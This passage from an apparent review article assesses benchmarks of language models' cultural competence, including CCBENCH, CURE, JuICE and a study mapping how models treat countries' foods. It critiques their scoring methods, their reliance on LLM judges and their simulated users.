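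Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the models under test, then listed which of 11 subjects each reply mentioned, such as cuisine or religious rituals. The researchers turned these lists into shares:

share of a subject = replies that mention the subject / mentions of all subjects added together

If 400 of the 425 replies mention food, and mentions of all 11 subjects total 4,000, cuisine's share is 10%. Subtracting the members' share from the model's gives the model's error on that subject in that country.

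The errors of any two models were almost the same, with correlations between 0.968 and 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models learned a shared bias from similar web text, and that switching models would hardly help. They suggest that this bias is Urry's tourist gaze.

Most of the agreement probably comes from how the shares are calculated. The members' shares seem to count only one subject per respondent, even though the paper prints some answers with several labels, while a model's reply could count towards all 11. A long reply to "tell me everything" will mention food, buildings, religion, festivals and nearly every other subject on the list. If every reply mentions all 11, each subject gets 425 of 4,675 mentions, or about 9%. Members gave buildings and places 45% on average, so any model that writes thorough replies will fall about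 36 points short on that subject and come out too high on sport and fashion.

Such errors will correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. The members' shares vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 12.6 points across the nine countries and 11 subjects. If two models gave every subject roughly 9%, with unrelated departures of about 2 points, their errors would still correlate at about 0.97, because each set of errors would consist mostly of the same survey figures with the sign reversed.

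MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues plot the models' shares but don't give the numbers, so readers can't check exactly how even they are. But they describe the replies as balanced and encyclopedic, which fits this explanation. They also write that the models give too much weight to all subjects equally, which is impossible if both sets of shares add up to 100%.

Within single subjects, the models' errors correlated less, at 0.82 on average and only 0.35 for events. Comparing within subjects removes the constant gap on buildings, but it still subtracts the same survey figures from every model. Correlating the models' shares with each other, without the survey, would show how alike the models are.

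Even if the replies are alike, "tourist gaze" is an odd name for them. Urry's tourists pick out a few striking things and ignore the rest, while a reply that mentions everything does the opposite. In this study, the members were the ones who kept bringing up the monuments.

The study also reports that GPT-4o and Claude, but not Gemini, matched members less well in countries culturally further from the United States. Evenly spread replies could also produce part of that pattern. On cosine similarity, one of the study's measures, 1 means identical proportions. A model that gave every subject the same share would score 0.71 against the Brazilian answers and 0.50 against the Japanese ones, because more of the Japanese respondents wrote about buildings. With nine countries, a few such differences can produce a trend.

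A fairer version of the study would ask models the same question that members answered, limit the reply to a sentence, and label people's and models' answers by the same rule. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that the people and the models got different prompts, but argue that real users make requests like the ones they gave the models. Still, a model that covers everything when a user asks for everything is only doing what it was asked to do. The study would need repeating anyway, because its three models are old by the end of 2026.

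The method's main attraction is that it would be fairly easy to repeat. The survey takes a few hundred replies per country, collected once, and a program can then compare any number of new models with it. However, the method ignores accuracy, so a reply that places *feijoada* in Mexico still counts towards cuisine. It also assumes that the survey answers are a good target, even though they include many monuments.

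### Users who share a culture but not its customs

Putting a custom into a situation tests whether a model can apply it. In the taarof scenarios of Sadr and colleagues, for example, the model has to respond to the taxi driver's offer rather than name the custom behind it.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) goes further by including users who never say where they come from and may not follow their culture's norms. It starts from health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) in Mosaica, a knowledge base that experts compile from interviews with communities. A model extracted values from these profiles and the norms that express them. Hesitating to ask questions, for example, expresses two Afghan values, respect for authority and politeness.

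The researchers then created ten fictional users per culture and randomly chose which values each one holds. An Afghan user who holds both of those values follows the norm about questions. A user who holds neither value avoids it, and a user who holds only one is neutral.

Each fictional user has 18 conversations with a chatbot, three of them about health. The user may mention eating halal food or letting an elder decide, but a filter removes statements such as "I am from Nepal." The model under test reads these conversations and then answers a question that a real person posted on a health forum. With 60 users and 52 questions, each model writes 3,120 replies. GPT-5.2 compares every reply with a checklist of what would suit that user.

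The table shows how often replies met the checklist for norms the user follows and for norms the user avoids. "No history" means the model received only the health question, and "told" means the prompt stated the user's norms outright.

| Model | Follows: no history | Follows: history | Follows: told | Avoids: no history | Avoids: history | Avoids: told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
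| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 23.7% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 25.5% |

(A fifth model, from the Qwen family, often returned no reply at all when the prompt contained extra context.)

Varadarajan and colleagues call success with avoided norms "stereotype resistance", and the models do far better at this than at responding to norms the user has signalled. But GPT-5.2 already met 47.3% of the avoided-norm items when it knew nothing about the user. Chatbot advice tends to address the patient as someone who decides alone, which suits a user who doesn't defer to elders. The conversations added only 4.4 points for avoided norms and 3.0 for followed ones, so the model barely reacted to either kind of user, and its usual advice happened to suit one of them. Varadarajan and colleagues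 similarly call the pattern a "Western default".

Telling GPT-5.2 to look for cultural cues in the conversations before answering raised the share of norms it followed to 10.3%. Even when the prompt stated the norms, no model got above 27%. Models may be bad at adapting, or the checklists may ask for too much. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but a reply about a rash that included most of those norms would be strange. A nurse in Kathmandu might give excellent advice and still miss most of them. The results include no human scores for comparison.

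GPT-5.2 also helped to produce this benchmark's conversations, wrote the checklists and marked the replies, and it then came first among the models that were given only the conversations. When two people and GPT-5.2 marked 50 replies, the people agreed with each other on 74% and with GPT-5.2 on 64% and 62%. This level of agreement is enough to detect large differences between models, but not small ones.

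The design is better than these particular scores because a model that relies on clichés can fail the test. A factual benchmark might reward the generic statement "Afghans hesitate to question a doctor", but here a model that applied it to every Afghan user would be wrong about many of them. The same design could work for Portugal. For example, two people in Lisbon might ask what to write to a colleague whose mother has died. One has mentioned going to Mass on Sundays, and the other has said that religion means nothing to them or to anyone at the office. A model that suggests having a Mass said in both cases is relying on a stereotype of Portugal and ignoring what the second user said.

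A program can generate thousands of situations like these, but the test is harder to repeat than it seems because the scores depend on one version of one grading model. Once its developer withdraws that version, nobody can score a new model in quite the same way. Someone also has to check that the fictional users resemble real people, and could start by asking ten members of the culture to describe which customs they keep and which they ignore.

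### Culture in tasks that nobody calls cultural

A benchmark builder can also test culture through tasks that are not labelled as cultural. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that researchers test culture mostly through trivia and treat tasks such as writing an email as neutral. They point out that in Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. English-language benchmarks for writing emails seldom check for this kind of opening.

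Korean grammar also marks the relationship between speakers, so a model has to choose a level of politeness in every sentence. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a little offended when it suddenly replied in informal speech. The reply may have contained no factual error. Oh and colleagues also note that "Good question!", a common opening in English, sounds awkward from a chatbot in Korean.

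Tests of general ability also contain hidden cultural knowledge. Oh and colleagues cite a finding that 28% of MMLU questions need culturally sensitive knowledge. Culture also matters when choosing tasks, before anyone writes a question. Classifying beer reviews as positive or negative is a standard exercise in the field, but it is of little use where alcohol is illegal. Few benchmarks include polishing the English of second-language speakers, which millions of people need.

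Ordinary tasks help question writers avoid touristic clichés. A request for an email to the boss mentions no dish, festival or costume, so guidebook knowledge helps little. Members of the culture are also likely to recognise the task as part of their lives, because they do it every week.

*Culture is Everywhere* is a position paper, so it offers examples and citations but no measurements of its own. Its main demand is that researchers examine every choice in an evaluation for cultural assumptions, a task that could continue indefinitely. A builder with a limited budget still has to decide which tasks come first, and it would be sensible to ask members of the culture what they use a chatbot for. Marking is harder, because no list of accepted answers covers a good email and somebody has to read each one.

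### Letting members judge

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description to testing. A thin evaluation checks whether the right things are present, while a thick one asks members of the culture what the result means to them and whether it represents them fairly.

The researchers worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, and studied pictures rather than text. Participants first wrote prompts for an image generator by combining an identity with a landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. Each person commented alone on the resulting pictures, and the participants then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left it to the participants to define a "good" picture and "representation".

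People judged the pictures on many grounds besides accuracy. They drew on their own experience of the places and groups shown, and they thought about how others already portray their country. According to Oh and colleagues, they also considered whether the symbols in a picture belonged together and whether iconic elements were missing. Deleting the icons is therefore a doubtful cure for clichés, because some members of a culture notice when they are gone.

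But the exercise began by asking for a landmark or an event, which invites touristic images. People who request a picture of a famous mosque will naturally care whether it looks right. They might have judged a picture of a bus queue in Lahore differently, and text differently again.

Judgements like these are expensive to collect and hard to repeat. A second group of 37 people could disagree with the first. Qadri and colleagues would probably count that disagreement as a finding rather than a fault, since they regard representation as something people argue about. They want researchers to use thin tests alongside these judgements.

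Ratings are also hard to compare across countries. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. The difference between an average of 3.4 in Osaka and 4.2 in Ohio may therefore reflect how people use the scale more than how well the model did. Asking members to mark what is wrong, or to choose the better of two replies, should reduce this problem.

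The most work comes later, because somebody has to read the new replies that each new model writes, whereas an answer key works for every future model. Suppose a builder has 100 prompts for one country, five models, and two members reading each reply. That is 1,000 readings, and every further model adds 200. With 30 countries and a new release every few weeks, no academic team could keep up, so most researchers who test free answers have a model mark them.

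### Whether a model can replace the judges

*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) reports that its automatic judge agrees well with people. This seems at first to contradict *JuICE* (2026), which reports that even the best automatic judges do badly.

CURE combines four datasets of situations in which somebody does something and the model has to say whether it is acceptable. In the thin version, the model gives only a verdict. In the thick version, it adds two to four sentences of explanation. Vo and Koyejo ran ten models on 1,000 items from each dataset in both versions, which makes 80,000 replies, and had GPT-5 score the explanations from 0 to 1. Each dataset has its own criterion:

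| Criterion | What the explanation should do | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | State every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Reflect the norm of the subgroup, not just the country | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Interpret a symbol correctly | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo conclude that verdict-only tests overestimate models' cultural competence. Their figures support this only in part. On a measure that counts rare verdicts as heavily as common ones, models averaged 0.67 when they gave only a verdict and 0.74 when they also explained it, so asking for reasons improved the result. The explanations did score low for coverage and specificity, but those scores are on a different scale from the percentage of correct verdicts, so a lower explanation score does not show that the percentage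 is inflated.

To check GPT-5's marking, three trained annotators rated 400 of the explanations. Their ratings correlated with GPT-5's between 0.72 and 0.81, depending on the criterion. The ratings differed greatly in about a fifth of cases. A quarter of those involved confusing a long explanation with a logical one, which Vo and Koyejo then corrected for.

The three annotators can't belong to all 145 cultures in the benchmark. They applied the same written rules as GPT-5, mostly by comparing an explanation with a norm already in the dataset. So the audit shows that GPT-5 can follow a marking scheme, but not that the norms are right. One of the four datasets, CultureBank, takes its facts from TikTok and Reddit comments, so a thick explanation of a cliché could get full marks if the comments contained the same cliché.

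JuICE collected 1,050 replies from three models to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers read each reply and marked any phrase that struck them as culturally or linguistically wrong, and two models also marked errors. Native speakers then reviewed the marked phrases and kept an error only if every reviewer accepted it. The study involved 44 native speakers and identified 7,470 errors.

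Many of these errors would never come up in a factual test. One story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another mentions the pleasant smell of jasmine in an Indonesian city, although Indonesians associate that smell with funerals and ceremonies. One reply claims that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in truffles or ice cream. An existing automatic check passed this because the reply was consistent with the documented fact that Koreans like their garlic bread sweet. The Korean readers knew of no such dessert.

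The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. Recall is the share of known errors that a model finds, precision is the share of its reported errors that match known ones, and F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
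| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the judges did, since related models had found some of the errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six best judges were best at catching wrong facts and plain mistakes in language, and worst at noticing that something essential was missing, where they caught between 19% and 31%.

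The score of 0.51 should be compared with what one Korean reader would score when trying to find the phrases another had marked, which would also be well below 1. A second native speaker only had to agree that a phrase was wrong after someone had pointed it out, which is much easier than spotting it unaided. Most of the readers came from universities, so they may have missed things that would bother older people. The judges are models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

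Adding definitions and examples of the error types to the judge's prompt raised Gemma 4's recall from 34% to 39%, mostly because it found more of the subtle cultural errors. Its precision fell from 60% to 52%, so its F1 score barely changed. Giving it examples of only plain mistakes made it worse at finding most kinds of subtle error.

CURE and JuICE disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because their judges had different tasks. In CURE, GPT-5 checked an explanation against a written norm, whereas the judge in JuICE had to find mistakes unaided. A model can do the first task reasonably well, which supports benchmarks like IndQA, where experts write the criteria and a model applies them. To find mistakes unaided, a model needs the knowledge the benchmark is testing. If it treats a coffee shop as a natural place for a student in Dhaka to sit, it will pass the same mistake in another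 model's story. Oh and colleagues warn of this circularity.

Models could still help people choose which items to review. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied ratings of whether content is safe, and estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters from too few cultures would probably call them safe by mistake. Models could not reliably replace the human raters, but they helped identify the items that people should rate. The same approach might reduce the work of reading stories and emails, but it would do little to catch omissions, because a model that overlooks a missing detail won't flag the reply.

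### Do factual scores predict useful help?

This extra effort would be unnecessary if models that do well on factual questions also served people better, but few researchers have checked whether they do. The most direct attempt is *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML. It takes up a proposal from *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), which argues that no model can know every culture, so benchmarks should measure how well a system handles cultures it does not know. That includes knowing that customs vary and working out with the user which ones apply.

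*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that looks at patterns across countries instead of single facts. The researchers asked eight models the same question about each of 170 countries. They did this for nine subjects, including food, religion, currency and holidays. For each country, they recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer. Comparing these probabilities gives a map of which countries the model treats as alike.

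Two numbers summarise the map. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in it, and the spectral gap ratio is high when countries resemble each other. Together they separate four kinds of subject:

| Subject | Distinct patterns | Resemblance between countries | What this means |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High | Much the same everywhere |
| Currency | Many | Low | Nearly every country has its own |
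| Food | Many | High | Local dishes, but neighbours share a lot |
| Religion | Few | Low | A few large blocs |

For comparison, 80 people from 16 parts of the world ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They ranked house numbers and convenience food among the least variable, and currency and national dishes among the most.

All eight models treated each country's food as if it were as distinct as its currency. Like the human participants, they correctly expected national dishes to differ, but they missed the overlap, such as the ingredients and cooking methods that neighbouring countries share. The researchers think the models have learned food as a set of stereotyped labels, one per country. That would fit GPT-4's habit of answering *seblak* to any question about West Javanese food. A benchmark that asks only for the name of the national dish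 cannot detect this fault, because a model that knew only the labels would get full marks.

Larger models were not reliably better. The 8B version of Llama did best, ahead of the 70B version, and Gemma's 2B and 9B versions scored about the same. The study tested no large commercial models and used only English, so the leading models of late 2026 may handle overlap between cuisines better.

The researchers then tested whether this matters to users. Ten volunteers described their breakfast habits, and GPT-4o played users with those habits. Six models each had to recommend a recipe, and another model rated how well each one learned about the user and how well the recipe fitted. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had done well on the maps, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Gemma, which does well on factual benchmarks, did worse. Aya-8B improved only when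 the prompt told it to ask about the user's background.

The paper concludes that its measure predicts help for users from unfamiliar cultures better than existing measures do. Six models, several of them from the same family, are weak evidence for that conclusion. Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides how they map world cuisine, and one of them may be better at conversation. A recommender that asks "What do you usually have in the morning?" can help a user without knowing much about cooking in 170 countries. The result better supports a weaker claim, that a good factual score does not guarantee useful help.

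Simulated users make such experiments easy to scale and fairly easy to repeat, but they can also hide what real users think. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and ranked the models much as the automatic judge had. They also found the recipes repetitive and shallow, mostly clichés or small variations on one dish, a problem that no ranking could have revealed.
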